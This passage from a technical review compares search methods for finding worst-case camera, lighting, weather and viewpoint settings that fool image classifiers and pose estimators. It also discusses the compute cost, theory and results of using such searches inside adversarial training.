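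In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) tested a landing system in which a neural network finds the four corners of a runway and a geometric solver calculates the aircraft's position from them. They varied the camera's roll, alone or with contrast, and counted a position error above 1,000 metres as a failure. Their gradient attack, APGD, adjusts its own step size, which removes one possible fault of the older test.

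On 100 images, APGD did no better than random search when only roll varied, and worse when both roll and contrast varied. GeoRobust, the version of DIRECT that Wang and colleagues developed for photographs, was the most damaging method. With roll limited to 10° and moderate changes in contrast, its median error passed 1,000 metres within two seconds per image, while APGD's levelled off at around 500 metres.

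Theau and Ducoffe attribute the gradient attack's poor result to local peaks, but their error score also jumps to a fixed 5,000 metres whenever the network misses the runway. No slope leads into that region, though a random draw can land there by chance. The solver may also have contributed. The gradient attack needed a differentiable replacement for the usual solver. The two had similar median errors, but the replacement's relative error averaged 58.6% on the network's predictions, so a few of its answers must have been very far off, and gradients through those answers may be unreliable.

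### Poses and lights in rendered scenes

Alcorn and colleagues compared three ways to find a pose that makes Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, misclassify an object as a chosen wrong class. They used 30 objects with 50 target classes each, and ran every method 50 times on each object-target pair. All runs began with 300 random poses, ten at each of 30 distances. Random search then tried 100 more poses near the two most promising distances, while the two gradient methods took 100 steps from the best pose found.

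| Method | Cost of one run | Runs that reached the target (median) | Highest target probability (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 400 queries | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 2,100 queries | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 300 queries and 100 gradients | 32% | 0.22 |

Alcorn and colleagues conclude that finite differences are substantially more effective than random search, but they matched the number of steps, not queries. Each step of central differences over nine parameters takes 18 queries. Two independent random searches would take 800 queries in total, and if each succeeds 78% of the time, at least one succeeds 95% of the time. With the same number of queries, random search would probably have reached the target more often than finite differences. The choice of targets favoured random search, because they were the wrong classes that random sampling had produced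 most often. Finite differences may still be better at raising the target's probability once a search has found a promising pose.

The 32% is not directly comparable with the other two results, because the two renderers differed slightly in their lighting and in how they divided each object's surface into triangles. Alcorn and colleagues report that finite differences also beat the differentiable renderer's own gradients when both methods used that renderer. That would suggest that the renderer's approximate gradients caused the difference, but the paper gives no data for this comparison.

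Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, used Redner and much smaller budgets. They compared three gradient attacks of five steps each with the worst of five sampled camera angles. They drew some angles at random and others from a Halton sequence, which spreads its points evenly. In the main comparison, the gradient attacks could change the object's shape as well as the camera angle. The table gives the accuracy of VGG-16, a convolutional classifier, in a separate test where the attacks could change only the angle.

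| Search over the camera angle | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 98.6% |
| Gradient, Carlini-Wagner method | 54.3% |
| Gradient, steps of fixed size | 61.5% |
| Gradient, steps proportional to the slope | 74.1% |
| Worst of 5 random, up to 43° | 58.2% |
| Worst of 5 Halton, up to 43° | 27.4% |
| Worst of 5 random, up to 17° | 83.0% |
| Worst of 5 Halton, up to 17° | 75.7% |

Five random draws over the wider range beat two of the three gradient attacks, and the Halton points beat all three. The wider range doesn't seem to have given sampling an unfair advantage, because five fixed steps of 0.15 radians also add up to 43° and the Carlini-Wagner attack's settings allowed it to go further. The large gap between Halton and random sampling is suspicious, since more even spacing usually brings only a small gain, so the random-sampling results are probably the safer comparison.

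Jain and colleagues call sampling inefficient because it takes five trials to produce one useful image. But their gradient attacks also take five steps, and each step takes as much computing time as about three forward passes plus the renderer's backward pass. In the same computing time, they could have sampled at least 15 angles.

Gradients are much more useful when lighting has many parameters. Liu and colleagues described the light around an object with 147 coefficients, 49 for each colour channel, and their attack usually needed fewer than ten gradient steps and took a few seconds. Estimating ten gradients by forward differences would take 1,480 queries. In their tests, optimized lights fooled the classifier more often than random lights within the same limits. However, they seem to have compared each optimized light with only one random light, as in the spotlight study by Watanabe and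 colleagues.

They then restricted the light to a model of the daytime sky with only three parameters. They still found failures, but say that having so few parameters made this harder. They give no success rates. Gradient search may get stuck more easily with three parameters, or the sky model may produce fewer lights that fool the classifier, which would hinder every method equally. Testing a grid of values for the three parameters would show which explanation is right.

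*Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (2017) found that its gradient attacks worked better on surface normals, which set the direction of the surface separately at each pixel, than on lighting or material, where one parameter changes many pixels together. This result compares kinds of parameters, so it doesn't show whether a derivative-free search would have done better on the lighting.

Madan and colleagues make the strongest claim against gradient methods and give it as one reason for using CMA-ES. They cite a finding that gradient attacks work only above 60 dimensions, but it comes from an earlier study of simple synthetic data. They report success rates on rendered scenes only for CMA-Search, so those rates don't show how much worse a gradient attack would have done. Jain and colleagues used the same renderer and found many failures with five gradient steps over the camera angle,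 although some of those views may lie outside the range of the training images.

### Random draws first, gradient steps second

Restarting a gradient search from several random points helps it escape low peaks. If the search would reach the highest peak from 10% of the settings in $S$, one random start has a 10% chance of reaching it and ten starts have a 65% chance. At 20 steps per start, ten starts use as much compute as 600 forward passes. Drawing 600 settings at random would have a 99.8% chance of including one from the worst 1% of $S$.

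Choosing the starting point with random draws, as Alcorn and colleagues did, usually takes less computation. With a limit of 100 forward passes for the stop sign and negligible rendering time, a tester could use 64 passes on random draws, which have a 96% chance of including a setting from the worst 5% of $S$. The remaining 36 passes are enough for 12 gradient steps from the most damaging draw, or for six rounds of central differences. As with any of these searches, the tester should report the most damaging setting visited, not the last one.

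Random draws are good at finding a bad region but slow at refining a smooth peak, so it makes sense to switch to gradients, which can refine the peak quickly once the search is close. The gradient steps add little if the tester only wants to know whether any failure exists and the random draws have already found one.

### Borrowing gradients from another renderer

If a renderer has no gradients, a tester can run the gradient search in a differentiable renderer and then render the result with the original one. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) tried this in *MeshAdv*, which makes small changes to the shape of a 3D object. They optimized the shapes with the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, then rendered them with the same camera and lights in Mitsuba, which is slower and more realistic.

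In the stand-in renderer, nearly every attack produced the wrong class it aimed for. In Mitsuba, DenseNet assigned the changed shapes to any wrong class in 59.8% of cases and Inception-v3 did so in 60.9%, with the Inception-v3 rate ranging from 32% for chairs to 83% for bicycles. The specific wrong class rarely carried over, so this kind of transfer is more useful for finding any failure than for producing a particular one.

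Xiao and colleagues also considered a scene whose camera and lighting settings are unknown. They first adjust the stand-in's camera until the object's outline matches the original picture, then adjust its lights until the brightness matches. While optimizing the shape, they vary these estimates slightly at random so that the attack doesn't depend on getting them exactly right. In one scene, the attack made a classifier label an airliner in the Mitsuba image as a hammerhead shark. They demonstrate the method on individual scenes and give no overall success rate.

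In *MeshAdv*, Xiao and colleagues used the same Neural 3D Mesh Renderer with which Alcorn and colleagues reached the target in only 32% of runs when searching over poses. The two results are not a controlled comparison, because Xiao and colleagues could move every vertex of the object and used up to 5,000 optimization steps. The results do fit the general pattern that gradients work better with many parameters, and they make the success of *MeshAdv* weak evidence for using a stand-in renderer to search over fog, sun and yaw.

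Another network can also stand in for the target classifier. Liu and colleagues found lighting conditions that fooled a ResNet, then tested them on other networks. They fooled AlexNet in 81.2% of cases and DenseNet in 43.5%.

Checking a setting found with a stand-in renderer's gradients takes only one query in the original renderer. If the setting doesn't cause a failure there, it may still be a good starting point for CMA-ES or for random draws nearby. But the stand-in has to reproduce the effect that causes the failure. If it renders no shadows, its gradients cannot lead the search to a sun angle at which a shadow falls across the stop sign.

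## What a search costs inside a training step

Testing a finished classifier takes one search per image. Adversarial training repeats the search every time a training image comes up, because the weights have changed since the last search. Using 100 queries per search is modest for a test, but in training it multiplies the compute needed for the whole run.

### Counting forward passes

Let one forward pass through the classifier be the unit of computation, and count a backward pass as two units. Ordinary training then costs 3 units per image, and a search with $n$ queries adds $n$ more. The training step still needs its own forward and backward pass on the worst image found, because the queries don't store the intermediate values that backpropagation uses. The slowdown is therefore

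$$\frac{3+n}{3}.$$

| Search for each image | Units per image | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| 10 queries | 13 | 4.3 |
| 100 queries | 103 | 34 |
| 2,000 queries | 2,003 | 668 |
| 10 gradient steps | 33 | 11 |

A training run that normally takes one day would take just over four days with 10 queries per image, about a month with 100, and nearly two years with 2,000. Ten gradient steps take as much compute as 30 queries, or about 20 if the attack doesn't compute gradients for the weights.

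These figures leave out the time to produce the images and to choose the settings. If producing an image takes as long as $\rho$ forward passes and choosing a setting takes as long as $\omega$, and nothing runs in parallel, the slowdown relative to training on stored images becomes

$$1+\frac{n(1+\rho+\omega)}{3}.$$

If a forward pass takes 1 millisecond and rendering an image takes 0.1 seconds, then $\rho=100$. Ten queries per image would slow training by a factor of 338 instead of 4.3, even if choosing the settings took no time.

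### Producing the images

ImageNet's usual training set has about 1.28 million images, and training runs often last 90 epochs (passes through the data). A search that makes 100 queries per image in every epoch needs 11.5 billion new images. At 0.1 seconds each, that takes about 36 years on one machine. At ViewFool's speed of a little over three seconds per query, the search would take nearly 1,200 years on one graphics card.

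The search is much more manageable for smaller problems. With 10,000 scenes, 30 epochs and 50 queries per scene in each epoch, it needs 15 million images, which one machine could render in about 17 days at 0.1 seconds each.

Rendered images don't depend on the classifier's weights, so a tester can store and reuse them. A 100-query search renders 9,000 images of each scene over 90 epochs. A full grid with 20 levels for each of the stop sign's three parameters has only 8,000 images per scene, so rendering it in advance would take less time. At 100 kilobytes per image, the grid would fill 8 terabytes for 10,000 scenes and about a petabyte for 1.28 million. A complete grid over nine parameters would be too large to be practical.

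Simple operations on photographs, such as rotation or a change of brightness, take far less computation. Training software commonly runs them on the computer's main processor while the graphics card trains on the previous batch, so they add no time unless the processor falls behind. Ordinary training uses one image every 3 units of computation, and an $n$-query search uses $n$ images every $3+n$ units. The search therefore needs images $3n/(3+n)$ times as fast, which is 2.3 times for 10 queries. This ratio never exceeds 3, so a processor with three times the capacity that ordinary training needs could keep up with any number of queries.

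Weather effects from a learned network fall between these two cases. Robey and colleagues train generative networks on unlabelled pictures to add such effects, because no formula describes how to change the weather in a photograph. Such a network can process images in batches, but it uses graphics card time that the classifier also needs. If it took as long per image as four forward passes of the classifier, 10 queries would make training about 18 times slower.

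### The optimizer's own time

Bayesian optimization needs a separate Gaussian process for every image, so the ImageNet run would need 115 million of them. Each would be out of date after one training step, because its scores were computed with the old weights.

Bayesian optimization needs little arithmetic compared with running the network. Factorizing the kernel matrix for 100 queries takes about 333,000 operations, and repeating this 100 times to fit the length scales takes 33 million, while one forward pass through ResNet-50 takes about 4 billion multiplications. Most of the delay comes from running many small calculations one after another. Even an overhead of 10 milliseconds per query would add 3.7 years to the ImageNet run. The 55-minute Bayesian search on the bird's-eye-view detector had a far larger overhead per query, though it ran over 2,000 queries. A graphics card can factorize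 the small matrices for a whole batch of scenes together, which should remove much of this delay, but the software has to be written for it.

CMA-ES avoids the problem. Hansen puts its own calculations at about two microseconds per query, which would add only about six hours to the ImageNet run.

### Searches that must wait for each score

A graphics card works efficiently only when it processes many images at once. Random search chooses all its settings in advance, so it never waits for a score. CMA-ES waits for scores after each generation, and standard Bayesian optimization waits after each query. The table compares the three methods for a training batch of 256 scenes and about 100 queries per scene.

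| Search | Images available at once | Rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 25,600 | 1 |
| CMA-ES, population of 7 | 1,792 | 14 |
| Bayesian optimization, one query at a time | 256 | 100 |

Even Bayesian optimization can use the graphics card's full capacity during training if it searches all 256 scenes in parallel, running each round for every scene at once. But the card is idle between rounds while the optimizer chooses settings and the renderer produces images. If each round added a 50-millisecond delay, the 450,000 training steps of the ImageNet run would take an extra 6 hours with random search, 3.6 days with CMA-ES and 26 days with Bayesian optimization.

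Splitting the batch in two can hide part of this delay, because the card can score one half while the renderer works on the other. Bayesian optimization can also propose several settings per round, but it then chooses some of them with less information. DIRECT already evaluates points in groups. *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection* describes a version that, in each round, collects the new points from all the boxes it will cut before running the model. Cutting one cube along all three parameters gives six points.

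### How exact the worst case has to be

Finding an optimum precisely can take many queries even on an easy function. *CMA-ES with Radial Basis Function Surrogate for Black-Box Optimization* (2025) reports that ordinary CMA-ES took 370 evaluations on a two-parameter test function and 2,010 on the eight-parameter version. Adding a surrogate model reduced these counts to 86 and 366. Inside a training step, 370 queries would slow training by a factor of 124, and 86 queries would slow it by a factor of 30.

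The theoretical reason for wanting an exact answer is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. Write the worst-case loss for one scene as

$$h(w)=\max_{s\in S}L(w,s).$$

If $s^*$ is the only worst setting for the current weights $w$, then

$$\nabla h(w)=\nabla_w L(w,s^*).$$

Training can find the worst fog, sun and yaw, hold them fixed, and compute the weight gradient as it would for any other image. The gradient doesn't have to account for how the worst setting changes with the weights.

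The version in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) requires the loss to be continuous and to have a continuous gradient in the weights, but not a gradient in the setting, so the renderer doesn't need to be differentiable. Jumps in the rendered image violate continuity, but searching over a finite list of settings avoids this problem because every function on a finite list counts as continuous.

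Ties cause more trouble. If several settings are equally bad, the worst-case loss changes in a direction $d$ at the rate

$$h'(w;d)=\max_{s\in S^*(w)}\nabla_wL(w,s)\cdot d,$$

where $S^*(w)$ contains all the worst settings. A training step reduces the worst-case loss only if it reduces the loss at every one of them.

For example, suppose thick fog and a low sun give the same loss, and the classifier has two weights. The weight gradient is $(1,0)$ in the fog and $(-0.5,1)$ under the low sun. A small step against the fog gradient lowers the fog loss at a rate of 1 but raises the low-sun loss at a rate of 0.5, so the worst-case loss rises. Combining 54% of the fog gradient with 46% of the low-sun gradient gives about $(0.31,0.46)$, and a small step against this combination lowers both losses at a rate of about 0.31.

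*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a founding paper of adversarial training, states that stepping against the gradient at any worst-case example reduces the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* and proposed combining gradients from several adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, their method improved robustness faster early in training. However, they report that ordinary adversarial training does better on networks with rectified linear units and batch normalization, a common design, and that current theory cannot explain why.

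Combining gradients takes more compute, since each extra setting needs its own forward and backward pass, or 3 units. But finding the near-ties takes no extra passes in a derivative-free search, because it has already scored them.

### Training on an approximate worst case

A search with a limited budget usually returns a setting whose loss is some amount $\epsilon$ below the maximum. Near a single smooth peak, the damage is limited. If the loss curves downwards around the peak with a curvature of at least $\mu$, the setting lies within $\sqrt{2\epsilon/\mu}$ of the true worst case. If the weight gradient also changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between settings, its error is at most

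$$K\sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{\mu}}.$$

Halving this bound requires reducing the loss gap to a quarter of its size. When the loss has several peaks, the bound no longer holds, because a low-sun setting may have almost the same loss as the worst fog setting but a completely different weight gradient.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search, but that adversarial training still works well in practice. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of the theorem for approximate maximizers, though such a proof still needs a search that gets close to the maximum.

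Worst-of-$k$ is simpler to justify. The worst of $k$ random settings is the exact maximum over that list, so, ties aside, the loss gradient at that setting is the correct gradient for the list. Training on many random lists reduces the expected worst-of-$k$ loss, a well-defined objective between the average loss and the true worst case. On average, a share $1/(k+1)$ of $S$ is still worse than the setting found, which is about 9% for 10 draws and 1% for 100, but 100 draws take about eight times as much computation per training image. A guided search can find worse settings with the same budget, but its objective is harder to write down because the model's weights also influence which settings it tries.

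### How quickly an answer goes stale

With batches of 256, the classifier's weights are updated 5,000 times before the same ImageNet image comes up again. By then the worst setting for that image may have changed. Training against a setting found even a few updates earlier can do harm.

Akimoto (2021), in *Saddle Point Optimization with Approximate Minimization Oracle*, analyses a simple function that shows how this happens. With one weight $w$, one scene parameter $s$ and a fairly strong interaction between them, it is

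$$L(w,s)=\frac{w^2}{2}+2ws-\frac{s^2}{2}.$$

For any weight $w$, the worst setting is $s=2w$ and the worst-case loss is $2.5w^2$, so the best weight is zero. Suppose training starts at $w=1$, where the search finds the worst setting $s=2$, and then reuses that setting for several gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Updates with the old setting | Weight | Loss at the old setting | True worst-case loss |
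|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −1.80 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.36 | −3.36 | 0.32 |
| 5 | −1.05 | −5.64 | 2.74 |

The loss at the old setting keeps falling, but after five updates the true worst-case loss is higher than at the start. If training continued until the loss at the old setting reached its minimum, the weight would be −4 and the worst-case loss would be 40.

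Akimoto studies what happens when both sides repeatedly move a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards their best reply to the other. If the interaction has strength $b$ (2 in the example), the process converges only when

$$\eta<\frac{2}{1+b^2}.$$

The limit is 0.4 in the example, so moving all the way to the best reply would fail. In Akimoto's experiments, no run converged at the limit, but every run converged at about 80% of it. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that alternating best replies may fail to converge even for a linear classifier.

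This problem affects ordinary adversarial training less because it searches again after each small weight update. But each search result is then used for only one update, so it is hard to justify spending 2,000 queries on it.

### Min-max optimization without gradients

*On the Application of Danskin's Theorem to Derivative-Free Minimax Optimization* (Al-Dujaili, Hemberg and colleagues, 2018) studies the harder problem in which neither the outer minimization nor the inner maximization has gradients, and uses evolution strategies for both. Its method, Reckless, searches for the worst case with restarts, then uses part of its budget to improve the solution against that case. The theoretical justification for Reckless relies on the same claim that Latorre and colleagues later disproved, so the justification holds only when the worst case is unique.

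Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested Reckless on six small mathematical problems and the design of a digital filter. Two of the problems had up to 50 variables on each side. With 100,000 evaluations split equally between the inner and outer searches, the method completed only 32 rounds, each with 1,562 evaluations for the inner search, whereas an ImageNet run has 450,000 training steps. On the filter, which had nine values to design and one to attack, Reckless came much closer to the optimum than three evolutionary rivals. Across the test problems, though, only one difference between Reckless and a rival was statistically significant.

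Liu, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, estimate gradients by comparing scores along random directions. Their method, ZO-Min-Max, takes one step to lower the loss and one to raise it, instead of solving the inner problem each time. Leaving out constants, they prove that its error shrinks like

$$\frac1T+\frac1b+\frac dq,$$

where $T$ is the number of iterations, $b$ the batch size, $d$ the number of variables and $q$ the number of random directions. More iterations shrink only the first term, so the method approaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where the gradients vanish, but may not reach the point itself.

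The proof assumes that the inner problem has a single, strongly curved peak. A stop sign with separate failures in fog and under a low sun would violate this assumption. The proof also doesn't separately treat the usual training situation, in which an image classifier has gradients for its weights but often none for the scene. One theorem covers problems with gradients only for the inner side, and the other covers problems with no gradients at all.

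The experiments were also very different from adversarial training. In one, Liu and colleagues looked for one perturbation of the pixels that would fool two classifiers on 40 photographs. The inner maximization set only four weights, one for each combination of classifier and image class. In the other, they corrupted the training data of a logistic regression model and cut its accuracy from 94% to below 70%. ZO-Min-Max did more damage within 500 seconds than a robust form of Bayesian optimization, which takes more computing time per iteration.

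Akimoto proves faster convergence for problems that are strongly convex in the outer variables and strongly concave in the inner ones. The error shrinks by a constant factor per round if $\eta$ is small enough and each search gets close enough to its optimum. *Saddle Point Optimization with Approximate Minimization Oracle and its Application* (Akimoto, Miyauchi and Maki, 2021) extends this work with Adversarial-CMA-ES, which uses a form of CMA-ES for both searches. A paper on two-level optimization, *Accelerating Black-Box Bilevel Optimization with Rank-Based Upper-Level Value Function Approximation* (2026), still lists Adversarial-CMA-ES among the existing evolutionary methods for such problems.

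In their application, a neural network with 99 weights steers a simulated model ship to its berth. The inner search varies the wind's speed and direction, ten coefficients that describe the wind's force on the ship, or all twelve. Each of the 20 runs could use up to one million simulations. The comparison method trained against 100 random conditions that stayed fixed throughout each run. The table shows how many controllers avoided hitting the berth in the worst conditions the researchers could find.

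| What the inner search could vary | Parameters | Adversarial-CMA-ES | 100 fixed random conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 2 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Force coefficients | 10 | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Both | 12 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The repeated search clearly helped with ten parameters, where 100 points cover the space thinly, but made almost no difference with two. Most controllers still failed when the wind was uncertain. On three of the mathematical test functions, neither Adversarial-CMA-ES nor any of the methods compared with it found the best worst-case solution. Akimoto and colleagues explain that their method can fail when the solution is not a saddle point, where neither side can improve by moving alone.

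The researchers also checked each finished controller by running 100 searches from different starting conditions, which took about 600,000 simulations with all twelve parameters. They write that longer runs with more restarts may improve the results. They also recommend narrowing the permitted conditions as much as possible, because combinations of extreme values may be unrealistic and make the worst case needlessly bad.

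## Training methods that spread the search over many steps

A search inside adversarial training can save each image's candidate settings and resume from them in the next epoch. Each training step then needs only a few queries, while the search as a whole uses hundreds. This works if the classifier changes slowly enough that settings that were hard for it one epoch ago are still fairly hard now.

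Suppose each image gets ten queries per epoch. If these are fresh random draws, about 9% of $S$ is on average worse than the worst setting found, in every epoch. If the search instead kept its worst setting from one epoch to the next, and the weights never changed, that share would fall to 1% after ten epochs and 0.3% after 30. Fresh draws would need 100 queries per image in each epoch to reach 1%.

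The weights do change, so the real gain is smaller. The simplest method with a memory tests last epoch's worst setting again, along with nine new random ones, and keeps the one with the highest loss. If a setting in the worst 1% of $S$ has probability $r$ of still being there one epoch later, the search ends up in the worst 1% in a long-run share

$$\frac{1-0.99^9}{1-0.99^9\,r}$$

of epochs. That is 49% for $r=0.9$ and 16% for $r=0.5$, compared with 10% for ten fresh draws. With $r=0$ it is 9%, because the repeated query is wasted.

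### SENSEI: one generation per epoch

SENSEI, a tool by Gao and colleagues, keeps a separate population of settings for each training image and runs one generation of a genetic algorithm per epoch.

1. In the first epoch, the classifier trains on the original images, and each image gets a random population.
2. In every later epoch, crossover and mutation produce new settings from that population.
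3. SENSEI applies each new setting to the original image and records the classifier's loss.
4. The variant with the highest loss replaces the image for that epoch's training, and the most damaging settings form the next population.

SENSEI chooses the next population only from the new settings. This avoids comparing new scores with scores computed on older weights, but SENSEI can lose its most damaging setting when none of the new ones is as damaging.

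Gao and colleagues trained 15 classifiers on five datasets: German traffic signs (GTSRB), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) and faces labelled by age (IMDB). One test used rotation, translation and shear. A harder test added zoom, brightness and contrast, but left out the two face classifiers because faces are sensitive to colour changes. SENSEI and worst-of-10 both tried ten variants for each image in each epoch, while random augmentation used one random variant without scoring it. The table gives mean robust accuracy.

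| Transformations | Classifiers | Ordinary training | Random augmentation | Worst-of-10 | SENSEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 4.8% | 65.8% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| 6 | 13 | 0.5% | 43.8% | 59.4% | 66.0% |

SENSEI beat worst-of-10 on every classifier, by 1.7 to 7.7 percentage points with three transformations and by 1.6 to 11.9 with six. On the 13 classifiers tested in both settings, the average gain rose from 4.5 to 6.6 points, which fits the expectation that guidance helps more in a larger space. Still, going from one random variant to the worst of ten improved results more than going from worst-of-10 to SENSEI.

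Compared with ordinary training, robust training raised accuracy on unchanged images in four of the five datasets and lowered it from 92.8% to 89.5% on Fashion-MNIST.

### How many queries the memory saves

Gao and colleagues also varied the population size for three classifiers. The table lists their results next to the worst-of-10 figures for the same classifiers. The last column shows how much longer training took with a population of 30 than with 3.

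| Classifier | Worst-of-10 | SENSEI, 3 | SENSEI, 5 | SENSEI, 10 | SENSEI, 30 | Time, 30 against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 83.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% | 88.7% | 89.4% | 9.9 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.9% | 61.7% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 70.1% | 8.5 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.2% | 75.0% | 79.3% | 81.2% | 83.1% | 9.5 times |

With five variants per epoch, SENSEI matched or beat worst-of-10 on all three datasets, so it needed about half as many queries for the same robustness. Going from 10 to 30 variants added less than a point on the traffic signs and about two points on the other datasets, but nearly tripled the training time.

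Training time also grew faster than the number of forward passes. Going from 3 variants to 30 multiplies the number of passes by 5.5, but training took 8.5 to 9.9 times as long. This suggests that producing and handling each variant took longer than running the classifier on it.

These differences should be treated with some caution, because the same Fashion-MNIST classifier reached 83.6%, 81.2% and 78.0% in three of the study's experiments under what look like nearly the same settings. That 5.6-point spread is larger than SENSEI's 4.4-point lead over worst-of-10 on this classifier in the main test. The lead is more convincing across all 15 classifiers, each of which Gao and colleagues trained five times.

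It is less clear whether the genetic algorithm or the memory produced the gain. On one GTSRB and one CIFAR-10 classifier, SENSEI's training loss started close to that of worst-of-10 and overtook it after the first few epochs, as expected of a search that accumulates progress. But by then the two methods were training different networks, so their losses aren't a direct comparison of the searches. The study also has no baseline that retests the previous epoch's worst setting alongside nine random ones. If that simple method did as well as SENSEI, crossover and mutation would be unnecessary.

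A method can also improve on worst-of-10 without a better search. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* keeps the random search and adds a penalty when the classifier's output changes with the transformation. On a similar CIFAR-10 classifier with two transformations, SENSEI reduced the error of worst-of-10 by 23.5%, and the reported reduction from the penalty was 21.9%.

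SENSEI's results come mostly from very small images and from transformations that a CPU can apply quickly. Gao and colleagues don't count the time these transformations take because, they say, it overlaps with the GPU's work. A slow renderer would take too long to fit within that overlap, so its time would have to be counted. The robust accuracies are upper bounds because the evaluation checked a finite set of transformed copies of each test image, not every permitted setting.

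### Skipping images the classifier already handles

Some images stop being difficult early in training. A second version of SENSEI skips the search for an image once the classifier's loss is 0.001 or less on the image and all the variants tried. It then checks the stored image in each epoch and resumes the search if the loss rises above that value. The table gives robust accuracy with three transformations, followed by training time in minutes.

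| Dataset | Worst-of-10 | SENSEI | SENSEI with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 84.0% (18.4) | 88.2% (18.8) | 86.1% (11.9) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 75.1% (28.2) | 79.7% (29.3) | 78.6% (20.9) |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.8% (192) | 70.7% (158) | 69.4% (120) |
| IMDB | 76.9% (946) | 81.8% (962) | 81.1% (952) |
| SVHN | 75.7% (58.8) | 80.2% (58.9) | 79.7% (51.5) |

Without skipping, SENSEI took about as long as worst-of-10 on four datasets, which makes sense because both score ten variants per image. It took less time on CIFAR-10, but the number of queries can't be the reason.

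Gao and colleagues report that skipping cut training time by 25% on average, and that accuracy stayed above that of worst-of-10 in every case. The saving depends on how many images become easy. On the traffic signs, training took over a third less time than with worst-of-10. On the faces, skipping saved no time, because age is so hard to predict that few images ever passed the test.

The rule for skipping images has to be strict. Gao and colleagues tried skipping an image as soon as the classifier labelled it and its variants correctly, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 69.4% to 49.4%. A correct answer can have a small margin, and ten variants can easily fail to include the setting that causes an error. Raising the loss threshold from 0.001 to 0.1 also sharply reduced one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy, to 51.7%, but reduced a Fashion-MNIST classifier's by only 1.4 points. A tester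 would therefore have to tune the threshold for each dataset, and testing each value takes a training run.

### One list for all images

Searching for one setting that harms many images at once takes far fewer queries than searching for each image separately. Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, used this kind of search in a training method a year before SENSEI. The method keeps a list of colour changes that initially contains only "no change", and applies a random entry from the list to each training image. At intervals, it searches for the combination of three or five changes that most reduces accuracy on a sample of training images, and adds the result to the list.

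The list keeps old failures, so the classifier continues to train on them after the search has found others. If one picture fails when darkened and another when brightened, the list includes each change only if it also harms enough other pictures for a search to select it.

On CIFAR-10, Volpi and Murino searched every five epochs, trying about 100 combinations on 2,000 images. Each search took about 200,000 forward passes, while five epochs of ordinary training took the equivalent of 750,000, so the search added about 27% to the computation. Ten queries for every image in every epoch would have added 333%.

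They ran the method with random search and with a genetic algorithm, and compared both with plain random augmentation. The table gives accuracy under the most damaging combination that a genetic search found for the trained model. CamVid consists of street scenes, and the model labels every pixel.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Random augmentation | List from random search | List from genetic search |
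|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.2% | 92.7% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.5% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 91.3% |
| CamVid | 31.1% | 81.1% | 82.4% | 82.2% |

The genetic algorithm helped only on CIFAR-10, and the evidence for that is weak because each figure averages three runs and the result for random search had a standard deviation of five points. The comparison with random augmentation on CIFAR-10 is also uneven, because 100 searches, each followed by five epochs, add up to at least 500 epochs, while the randomly augmented classifiers trained for 200. On MNIST, where the number of updates was the same, the list gained about five points.

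The test is much easier to pass than the one for SENSEI because it applies the same combination to every image. A classifier could pass it and still be vulnerable to a different combination on each image.

### Camera positions in a radiance field

Rendering an object from a new camera position takes much longer than rotating a photograph, so Ruan and colleagues spread their search over even more training steps. Their viewpoint-invariant adversarial training gives each object a mixture of 15 normal distributions over the six camera parameters that ViewFool searched. A natural evolution strategy adjusts the mixture's weights, means and spreads, using 100 views per iteration rendered with Instant-NGP, a fast form of neural radiance field.

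The training set has 900 synthetic objects, nine from each of 100 ImageNet classes. In the first epoch, every object gets 50 iterations, or 5,000 queries. In each of the remaining 59 epochs, the version in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* picks one random object per class and runs ten more iterations from where that object's search had stopped. The other objects keep their old distributions. The total is

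$$900\times5{,}000+59\times100\times1{,}000=10.4\text{ million queries}.$$

Updating every object in every epoch would take 57.6 million.

Training updates each object's distribution every nine epochs on average. Over that interval, a distribution stays useful for longer than a single setting would because it covers many bad views, and training can draw new ones from it in every epoch without another search. The classifier may learn to handle some of those views but still do poorly on others.

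Ruan and colleagues noticed that the distributions narrowed late in training and that the classifier then overfitted to a few viewpoints. They also saw that different sofas had similar bad views. So half the time, they draw an object's camera position from the distribution of another object in the same class, which restores some variety without more searching.

A search took three minutes per object on one V100 graphics card, compared with eight hours for ViewFool. Most of that speed-up probably comes from the renderer, since fitting a mixture shouldn't take fewer samples than fitting a single distribution. If three minutes covers the 50 iterations of the first epoch, all 10.4 million queries would take a little over four days on one card, compared with nearly two years at ViewFool's speed.

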